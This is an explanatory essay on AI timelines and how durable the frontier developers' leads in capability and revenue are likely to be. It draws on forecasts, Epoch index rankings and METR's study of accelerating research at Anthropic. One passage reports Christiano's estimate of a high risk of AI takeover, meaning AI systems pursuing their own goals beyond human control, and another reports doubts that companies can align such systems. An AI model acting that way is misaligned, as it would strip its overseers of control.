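# AI Timelines and the Durability of Market Leadership Among Frontier Developers

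## What do leadership, durability and timelines mean here?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach particular levels of ability, such as doing the work of the researchers who build it. Market leadership means selling more than any other company, and its durability is how long a company keeps that position. If AI that can do AI research is a year or two away, the companies with the best models today will probably get there first, because a newcomer would need longer than that to catch up. If it is ten years away, newcomers have far more time, and who was ahead in 2026 may not matter much.

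Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what someone means by "ahead", by "stay ahead" and by "there".

### Who is in front at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are among the few most capable in the world. At the end of 2026, three companies clearly qualify, all American: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. These three are the incumbents, and any developer not at the frontier is an entrant, whether it is new, foreign or has fallen behind. "Few" has no natural cut-off, but FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of predictions from a forecasting company, uses the top five on a recognised index. It also counts a laboratory that releases nothing if credible reporting and expert judgement place its model in that class.

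The neolabs of that title are research-first start-ups that raise very large sums before they have significant products or revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised about $8 billion and deliberately releases no products. Some entrants copy the leaders, for instance by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Others bet on a new paradigm, a different basic method from the one behind today's strongest systems. Those systems are large language models, which learn from text and are improved by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

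The developer with the most capable model, released or not, holds the capability lead. The most convenient measure for released models is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, level with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's score therefore differs between the two Epoch publications by two points, as much as the lead Lee reported for Astra, so a lead that small is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

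Two newer releases, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the ECI in November, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* When Hong tried them on Epoch's own work, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The order also changes with the test. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but still judged it bad at software engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to share the capability lead in public models, with Google close behind.

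Unreleased models, which outsiders mostly cannot see, could change that assessment. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks Google has largely closed the gap in public models but probably still trails in unreleased ones.

The market lead, meaning the largest share of revenue or use, is harder to pin down. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It is less clear which of those two is ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month times twelve) had been growing tenfold each year, and Kokotajlo (2026) noted in April that the trend had held into the $10 billion range. Anthropic also spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a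 year, against OpenAI's threefold. But spending and growth rates don't show whose revenue or use is larger, so these figures are compatible with either company being first. Google is harder still to place because much of its AI revenue comes through advertising and cloud services.

A developer can lead in capability without leading the market, and vice versa. FutureSearch describes Thinking Machines Lab, which sells tools and mid-tier models, as the neolab most likely to become a great business without ever leading in capability. Safe Superintelligence could have the world's best model and no customers if its plan worked.

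### Three claims about staying in front

Durability is how long a lead lasts. People who expect today's leaders to last may mean that one company will stay first, that the current group of leaders will stay ahead of everyone else even if their order changes, or that one country, in practice the United States, will stay ahead.

The claim about a single company is the easiest to disprove. It stopped being true in the autumn of 2026, at least on the ECI, when Claude Opus 5.5 drew level with GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI no longer held first place alone. The claim about the group remained true because Anthropic was already one of the leaders. The claim about the country would remain true even if Google's next Gemini passed both models, because first place would stay in the United States.

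The present group of leaders could also lose its place while the United States kept its lead, for example if Thinking Machines, which is based in San Francisco, overtook all three incumbents. The United States would lose its lead only if a developer from another country moved ahead. The distance such a developer would have to cover can be measured in at least one field, cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models (those whose developers do not publish the trained weights) had six to seven months earlier.

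A claim about "the present group" also needs a date. Tadepalli recalls having dismissed DeepMind and seen the field as a race between two developers before Gemini 4 arrived. By a list made then, Google would be a new entrant that joined within months, while by a list from the end of 2026 it is an incumbent. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions about how easy it is to join the group, which is a reason to fix the list before arguing about it.

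### Lag and gap

There are two ways to say how far behind a follower is. The calendar lag is the number of months after the leader at which the follower reaches the same capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's model is than the follower's at one moment. If the leader has been improving steadily, the two are linked:

capability gap = leader's rate of improvement × calendar lag

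METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an internal index (a different scale from Epoch's) until October 2025, and about 29 points a year after that.

Suppose a rival reaches every score exactly six months after Anthropic. At the old pace of 15 points a year, the rival trails by 7.5 points, and at the new pace of 29 points a year, it trails by 14.5. The gap nearly doubles even though the lag is still six months. To stay only six months behind, the rival has to speed up as much as Anthropic did, half a year later. If the gap instead stays at 7.5 points, the lag roughly halves, because Anthropic covers that distance in about three months at the new pace.

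This is why one observer can report that followers are as close as ever while another, using the same data, reports that the leader is pulling away. The lag suits someone asking when a rival will pass a given milestone. The gap matters more to a customer choosing a model today, although twice the index points need not mean twice the usefulness. The 29 is uncertain. METR's central estimate is that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are.

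### What a timeline is a forecast of

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. The best ones are probability distributions, giving for example a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. People tend to leave out the milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people are talking about different milestones, including the development of a system with particular abilities, visible effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone being dead.

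The milestones that matter for who leads are mostly about ability. The most careful definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its Superhuman AI Researcher comes later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. This is close to "automated AI research", in which AI systems do all or nearly all of the work of improving AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the furthest off, and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Superintelligence" usually refers to something at or beyond this last level,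 though some writers use the term more strictly than others.

These tests concern what a company would prefer if it had to choose, so the milestone could arrive without any company dismissing anyone. It could also arrive inside a company months before the public heard of it.

The date of a milestone is separate from the speed of takeoff, the period of progress after AI systems take over most AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems at the leading company begin 2027 able to do most of a research engineer's job and outdo all humans at all tasks by the end of the year. The forecasters called that pace roughly their median guess and thought progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster, so the same progress from the same starting date might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

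That range largely determines whether a rival can catch up. In the scenario, the leader's competitors are three to nine months behind. A competitor six months behind automates its own research with four and a half years of the takeoff left in the slow version, but in the fast version the leader has finished before that competitor starts. Two people can therefore agree that automated research will arrive in 2027 and still disagree about whether anyone can catch up afterwards.

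### The forecasts as they stood in late 2026

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, after METR published its study of Anthropic. Paul Christiano was among those who gave new figures, speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and had recently joined OpenAI's board.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
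| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Christiano, in Patel, 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence: AI much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if developers do not slow down |
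| Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli, 22 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 |
| FutureSearch, August 2026 | "Superhuman capabilities" | Around 2031 |

The AI Futures Project's dates had been considerably later. In April, Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had a median of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder, the easiest of the three milestones, and his colleague Eli Lifland had a median of mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

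Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also re-ran their full model, keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and got a median of February 2027.

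The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of their input comes from one company. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought them very unlikely to change the main conclusions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler argument, that naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The result depends mostly on that condition. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the group's study.

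FutureSearch's 2031 date is not directly comparable to any of the above. The company first posted its piece in August, before METR's study came out, and the date comes from its earlier work on the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. "Superhuman capabilities" is also a looser target than the AI Futures Project's definitions. The date is best read as a forecast from before the November evidence, and it may well have changed since.

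In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Christiano also said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and the headline of *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) includes the three years. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and people cannot stop them. Very capable AI could arrive without a takeover, so the coin flip does not estimate when it will arrive, and his one-in-three figure is the one to compare with the others.

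Tadepalli's doubts are the most useful for separating the milestones. He largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post but later grew less comfortable with that position. He objects that the speed-up may have come from Anthropic giving its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out. Even if METR is right, its study covers only AI taking over AI research and contains no evidence on whether an AI that is superhuman at that job would soon be superhuman at everything else. Progress elsewhere might have to wait for data from outside AI research, a bottleneck that Tadepalli finds plausible but does not claim to have shown. If he is right, a company could automate its own research in 2027 and still be years away from AI that beats the best lawyers, managers and biologists at their own work.

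## Why would short timelines favour today's leaders?

The case for today's leaders has three premises:

1. Reaching the frontier takes an entrant several years.
2. AI will take over AI research sooner than that.
3. Whoever leads when this happens stays ahead afterwards.

The premises about entry and timing concern who will be ahead when advanced AI arrives. They don't show that the lead will last. If that lead could fade, the incumbents might get there first and be overtaken a few years later.

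### From fifteen companies to two

By December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, people working on AI governance were arguing that short timelines would favour existing developers. In one early version of the argument, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) arrived before 2030, there was an 85% chance that an organisation already trying to build it would be the one to succeed. This was mostly because companies that train very large models accumulate internal software and techniques that a new organisation was unlikely to reproduce from scratch in a couple of years. That left fewer than fifteen candidates. For the period after 2030, the estimates were a 90% chance that more companies would be in the race and an 80% chance that some governments would have joined it.

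Four years later the 85% looks reasonable, since Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were all building large models in 2022. The same forecast's ranking of the candidates has been less accurate. It put OpenAI and DeepMind first, then the other big American technology companies, then recently founded laboratories. Its examples of recent laboratories included Adept, Inflection and Cohere, but not Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021 and which now shares the capability lead.

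Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) gives a more careful version of this argument. The research note, which is mainly about how people worried about AI should spend their time and money, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and describes a different set of likely leaders for each.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Likely leader | Chance that the US rather than China wins the race to AGI |
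| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's front-running American companies | 95% |
| 2035 | Probably still American, but perhaps a different company or a government project; China is a substantial possibility | 80% |
| 2045 | The US and China about equally likely | 50% |

The percentages apply to countries and are one author's estimates, from a note that Forethought labels as rough. For companies, Forethought gives only the verbal judgements in the middle column. From those judgements, it concludes that investing in the current front-runners is most valuable if timelines are short, because a longer wait leaves more time for other companies to overtake them or for an "AI winter", a slump in progress and funding, to lower their valuations.

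FutureSearch applies the same reasoning to neolabs, and regards investment in them as a bet that AI will not take off soon. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any neolab has anything serious. This claim is much bolder than the one from 2022, because it narrows the possible winners from almost fifteen companies to two.

FutureSearch reaches this conclusion even though it expects superhuman capabilities around 2031, not 2027. It expects Safe Superintelligence to be the first neolab with a frontier model, at a median date of April 2031, so on dates alone the odds that the lab would have one by then are close to even. FutureSearch's confidence in the incumbents must also rest on other factors, mainly that the neolabs have much less money and computing power.

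### How long entry takes

An entrant needs knowledge and computers, and the incumbents clearly think their knowledge is worth protecting. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It explained that the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes that its rivals are missing something useful. The redactions don't show how long rivals would need to work it out for themselves, and researchers who leave to found their own companies take much of it with them.

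Researchers who leave a leading developer to found a neolab can't take its computers with them. Quartz (2026) reported on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, measured by the electrical power data centres draw. That was three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI expected to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and thought Anthropic would have seven or eight by the end of 2027. FutureSearch's median forecast for the best-equipped neolab is 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, less than half of what OpenAI reported for 2025. An entrant that started with 0.3 gigawatts and tripled its capacity every year, as OpenAI says it did in 2025, would need a little over three years to reach ten gigawatts.

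OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that its advantage was growing, but Anthropic has since matched it in public models despite having less computing capacity in 2025. So a moderate advantage in computing power doesn't determine which company leads among those that already have a lot of it, though a tenfold advantage probably does.

Some evidence suggests that entry can be much faster. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, counted six laboratories at the frontier, up from two six weeks earlier. Z.ai joined in June and SpaceXAI in July. But the company set the threshold at a fixed score of 51 on its own index, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5, had 60. A developer that keeps improving will eventually cross a fixed threshold, even if it gets no closer to the leader. Some of the newcomers were closer, though, as the top three models came from three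 different laboratories and Fable 5's lead had narrowed from four points to one.

These companies had also been training models for some time before they crossed the threshold. Entry takes years, but several entrants started long ago. A short timeline therefore protects the incumbents very well against a company founded in 2027, but much less against Meta, which has been building large models for years and can pay for its own data centres.

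### Whether a lead at that moment would last

The third premise has the least direct evidence, because no company has yet fully automated its research. Economic models can at least show what would have to be true for it to hold. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two rival economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. The follower can counter this by imitating the leader and investing in catching up.

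Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions and found two kinds of outcome. The follower catches up if imitation and the slow pace of investment dampen the feedback enough. Past certain thresholds, the feedback outweighs these effects, and even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in a self-reinforcing loop, is enough to cause this dominance, but income from wide use can cause it too. A follower that responds while the gap is small does far better than one that waits, and dominance that comes from an intelligence explosion is the hardest to undo.

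This makes lasting dominance possible without making it likely. The model also describes economies, and imitation is probably stronger between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from the same pool of researchers and raise money in the same markets, so either should be able to catch up with the other more easily than China could catch up with the United States. If so, a country could have a lasting lead even if none of its companies did.

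The model also assumes that people can deploy AGI reliably and stay in control of it. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, think companies are not on track to align one, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers intend. A company that lost control of its AI would not have a lead that benefits its shareholders. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system if someone builds one soon, and possibly the trained model itself.

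Sytsma's account applies whatever the date. If the feedback is strong enough, a developer leading in 2045 would be as hard to dislodge as one leading in 2027. Short timelines matter because they affect which developer gains that lasting lead.

### Three reasons early dates and incumbents go together

People who expect advanced AI soon also tend to expect today's leaders to build it. There are three separate reasons for this, which are easy to confuse because they all support the same conclusion.

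The most obvious is that entrants have less time. This is the only reason that is about time as such.

Another reason is that early automation of AI research would suggest the present method is sufficient. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, today's language models are very likely good enough to do it, because there is hardly time to develop and scale up a replacement. Forethought makes this point in a discussion of safety, but it also matters for leadership because the incumbents' know-how is mostly about training this kind of model. If AI research is still not automated in 2040, it becomes more likely that the present method ran into a limit, which would make some of that know-how obsolete.

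Suppose governments stopped all frontier training for eight years. Timelines would lengthen by eight years and entrants could use the time to build data centres and hire people, but nobody would learn from the pause whether language models are good enough. Someone who favours the incumbents mainly because entrants are short of time should therefore change their mind a lot, while someone who favours them mainly because the present method works should hardly change their mind.

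Today's leaders might also keep their advantage even if AI eventually moves to a new paradigm. In a December 2025 post on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo found it plausible that current systems are weak because they don't keep learning on the job and need too much data. He wasn't sure that either weakness had to be fixed to automate AI research, and he expected paradigm changes to follow soon after AI had dramatically sped up research. In that case, the company with the automated researchers would probably find the new paradigm first, and an entrant that had bet on it from the start would have little time to benefit.

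Finally, early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff, which gives followers less time to respond. Forethought offers two explanations. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the quickest of the three to improve and probably the first that AI will take over, so an early takeoff would come mainly from better software. Second, if each step of progress is hard, the milestone arrives late and progress after it is slow too.

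The AI Futures Project's model quantifies the connection. It tracks the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of AI research, and compares how long each doubling of that factor takes with how long the previous one took. The comparison assumes full automation and counts only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first. If each takes 1.2 times as long, which is the model's median, ten take about 26 times as long as the first. If the first doubling took six months, ten would take about 19 months in the fast case and 13 years in the slow case, although growing computing power would shorten the slow case in practice.

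The ratio was below 0.7 in 17% of all simulated runs, but in 35% of the runs in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027. An early date therefore roughly doubled the chance of a very fast takeoff, though about two-thirds of the early runs didn't have one.

The forecasters built part of this correlation into the model by specifying that fast progress in coding should tend to go with fast progress in research taste. Some of it also arises because the same settings make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. Kokotajlo himself doubted the correlation. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then, and because the first methods to succeed would use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. The model also failed to predict the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026. The link between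 short timelines and fast takeoff is plausible, but it is too weak to show by itself that short timelines favour today's leaders.

### The group and the company

Simple arithmetic shows which developers a lack of time would protect, and how much. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that outsiders displace the leading group at a constant rate of 10% a year, where displacement means that first place passes permanently to a company outside it. The chance that the group is still in front after *t* years is then

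S(t) = e^(−0.1t)

Now suppose that the group has three members, that first place changes hands among them every six months on average, and that each change is equally likely to favour either of the other two. The chance that today's leader is in first place after *t* years, as long as the group survives, is

P(t) = 1/3 + (2/3) × e^(−3t)

The formula starts at 100% and falls towards one-third, because after enough changes each of the three companies is equally likely to be first. The 3 in the exponent is two changes a year multiplied by 3/2, because a company that loses first place can win it back.

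| End of | Years from the end of 2026 | The group is still in front | Today's leader is first, if the group is in front | Today's leader is first overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 1 | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| 2035 | 9 | 41% | 33% | 14% |
| 2045 | 19 | 15% | 33% | 5% |

Moving the milestone from 2035 to 2027 raises the group's chance of surviving by about 50 percentage points, but it raises the leader's chance of holding first place within the group by only about three. The leader's overall chance rises from 14% to 33%, nearly all of it because the group is more likely to survive, and the leader's two rivals in the group gain almost as much. Today's leader would be more likely than not to hold first place within the group only if the milestone were less than about five and a half months away.

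So short timelines protect the three incumbents as a group far more than they protect any one of them. An investor convinced that AI research will be automated in 2027 has good reason to own shares in all three, but only weak reason to prefer whichever is ahead this month.

This holds for quite a wide range of assumptions. If outsiders displaced the group at 30% a year, its chance of still leading would be 74% for 2027 but only 7% for 2035. The rate need not be constant. Forethought's percentages for the United States imply a displacement rate of about 2% a year between 2027 and 2035, and about 5% a year in the following decade. Those rates are for a country, which should be harder to displace than three companies within it. If the group's rate also rises over time, the contrast between short and long timelines is sharper than the table shows.

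The conclusion is more sensitive to how easily others can join. The July count of six laboratories shows that a group can stay in front while growing. If three newcomers became full equals and first place changed hands among all six companies at the same overall rate, today's leader would have a 24% chance of being first after one year. The chance that any of the original three would be first would be 55%, far below the 90% in the table. The July newcomers weren't equals in this sense, at least at the time, because first place didn't change hands while they were arriving. But the 90% depends on first place, and not only the top ten, remaining hard for newcomers to reach.

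Few people are certain of a single date, so the rows need weighting by the probability of each date. Someone who puts 50% on 2027, 30% on 2035 and 20% on 2045 should give the group about a 60% chance overall. With weights of 10%, 40% and 50%, the chance falls to about 33%. A change in timelines can therefore change the estimate a lot, but only if it moves a large share of the probability, which shifting the median by a year or two often doesn't do.

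### Years or rounds of competition

This argument assumes that a leader's chance of being displaced depends on how many years pass. The main objection is that it may depend on how many rounds of competition take place, where a round is the time leading companies take to release a new generation of models. When progress speeds up, rounds get shorter, so a challenger gets the same number of attempts in fewer months.

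Suppose the milestone is ten rounds away, and an outsider displaces the group in 5% of rounds. The group's chance of surviving all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each round lasts six months, the milestone is five years away, and the yearly rate used above gives almost the same answer, 61%. If everyone's progress runs five times as fast, the ten rounds fit into one year, and the yearly rate gives the group a 90% chance. But if the risk depends on the number of rounds rather than the time elapsed, the group's chance is still about 60%, because it still has to get through ten rounds.

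There is some evidence that faster progress shortens a model's time in first place. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median stay since then has been about seven weeks per model. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. More competitors and more frequent releases could explain the turnover just as well as faster progress.

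If the objection is right, it matters why a timeline is short. If AI needs less improvement to reach the milestone than people thought, fewer rounds remain and the incumbents are safer. If the required improvement is unchanged but companies are progressing faster, as many rounds remain as before. The forecasts that moved in November 2026 did so mostly because METR reported a faster pace, which brings the date forward without removing any rounds. That news should therefore have raised confidence in the incumbents by less than the change in dates suggests.

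However, METR measured the pace at one company, and the number of rounds stays the same only if the followers speed up too. If Anthropic has become twice as fast and its rivals haven't, the rivals get no extra attempts in the time that remains, and each attempt has to close a larger gap. The most important unknown is probably whether faster research spreads to the followers or stays with the leader.

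The objection also applies much less to anything that takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Faster research won't speed up building a data centre, connecting it to the grid or getting a new chip factory running, at least not within a year or two. An entrant that is short by several gigawatts faces the same construction schedule whether a model generation lasts six months or six weeks. The incumbents already have the data centres, so first place among them can change hands as fast as they can train new models. Faster progress therefore leaves much of the incumbents' protection against entrants in place, but removes most of the little protection the leading company had against the other incumbents.

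Renting computing power is the main way for an entrant to start without waiting years for its own construction. According to FutureSearch, the neolab Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's own AI business was among the developers that reached the frontier in July, so SpaceX could end the lease if it would rather use the computers itself.

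## How long have leads lasted, and how fast have newcomers arrived?

Since 2023, a model has typically held first place for only weeks. Companies have often held it longer because they replace their own best models with better ones. Several newcomers have come close to the frontier within about three years of their founding, but most then fell back, and only Anthropic later took first place.

### How the index ranks models

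In July 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each model had held first place on the ECI, which then covered 168 models released since January 2023. The index draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from model developers and benchmark creators.

Few models have taken every test, so a plain average would flatter those that happened to take the easy ones. The index instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

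score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the scores it has, and sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

A model takes the lead when it outscores every earlier model by any margin. By this rule, GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The seven-week median covers the 17 models that have led since GPT-4. The index doesn't score models from before 2023, so GPT-4's lead can't be compared with earlier ones, though Epoch thinks earlier models probably didn't lead for long.

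### Counting companies instead of models

In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, first place changed 17 times, but only nine of those changes moved it to a different company. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another. The Decoder described this record as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover among companies.

| Company in first place | From | Days | Leading models |
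| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
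| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | At least 84 | Claude Fable 5 |

Between the end of GPT-4's lead and the release of Fable 5, OpenAI was in first place for 662 of 831 days, or 80%. Anthropic and Google each took the lead twice in that period, and each time OpenAI took it back, after about six weeks on average. OpenAI's leads averaged about five and a half months.

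The lead changed hands almost twice every six months, but OpenAI kept regaining it, so this doesn't look like a contest among three equal companies. A bet in early 2024 that OpenAI would be ahead on a randomly chosen later day would have done well, even though its individual models kept losing the lead.

The second half of 2026 has been more even. Fable 5 was still first on 1 September. OpenAI then regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra, the tenth time the lead had changed companies. Anthropic had drawn level by late October, and both companies were still at the top in November. In all this time, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place.

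The same three companies have led in user votes, though not always in the same order. Arena is a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a summary by a Japanese bank, lists Arena's top models each July. An OpenAI model was first in 2023 and 2024, a Google model in 2025 and an Anthropic model in 2026. Arena and the ECI had different leaders in July 2024 and July 2025.

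People in the industry seem to have perceived more upheaval than the ECI shows. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) reports that OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google came to be seen as the leader. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool became popular. OpenAI then nearly caught up in coding and released GPT-5.5. On the ECI, Google led for only 23 days of that period and Anthropic didn't lead at all. Axios was describing capability but also sales and reputation, which can change while the same company stays first on a general index. Several business customers were already avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch.

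### How long newcomers took

How long entry takes depends on what counts as arriving. The strictest standard is taking first place, which only Anthropic among the recent newcomers has done. Under a looser standard, a company arrives with the release that brought it closest to the leader. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores for both that release and the company's position in August 2026.

| Company | Founded | Closest release | Time since founding | Points behind the leader at release | Points behind in August 2026 |
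| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | About 3 years | None (took first place) | None (in first place) |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 months | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 18 months | 3.0 | 7.3 |

DeepSeek's 18 months is the most impressive of these figures, and R1 came out only five weeks after o1, the model it trailed. In May 2024, the company's earlier DeepSeek-V2 was also about three points behind the leader, but it still scored below GPT-4, which was almost fourteen months old. The frontier had moved so slowly since GPT-4 that a gap of about three points meant a lag of more than a year.

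The three companies started with quite different resources:

- Anthropic's founders had worked on large models at OpenAI. They raised $124 million in their first funding round in 2021 and rented their computers. By the time Claude 3 Opus came out, Amazon and Google had promised the company up to $6 billion between them.
- xAI started with Elon Musk and eleven other founders, and raised $6 billion in May 2024. It built its own data centre, Colossus, with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
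- DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for it and had already bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. It had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out.

There is no obvious minimum amount of computing power that a newcomer needs to compete. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 3, a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used for R1, yet R1 scored slightly higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI because R1 is a reasoning model, a kind that OpenAI had already shown to be effective, and the estimates leave out experiments and failed training runs. Still, a team that knew what to aim for could come close to its competitors' performance with far less computing power.

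Having plenty of money and chips didn't keep Meta close to the lead either. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 was one point behind the leader. Nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick was almost twelve points behind. Epoch estimates that Meta trained Maverick with about one-seventeenth of the computing power it had used for the largest Llama 3.1.

Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, and recruited heavily from competitors. The first result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and was six points behind on the ECI. By August, Muse Spark 1.2 was about seven points behind. Users like these models better than the ECI would suggest, since MUFG lists Muse Spark 1.1 fifth on Arena in July, behind four Claude models. Meta recovered roughly half its lost ground on the ECI in a year, but it hasn't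 returned to its 2024 position.

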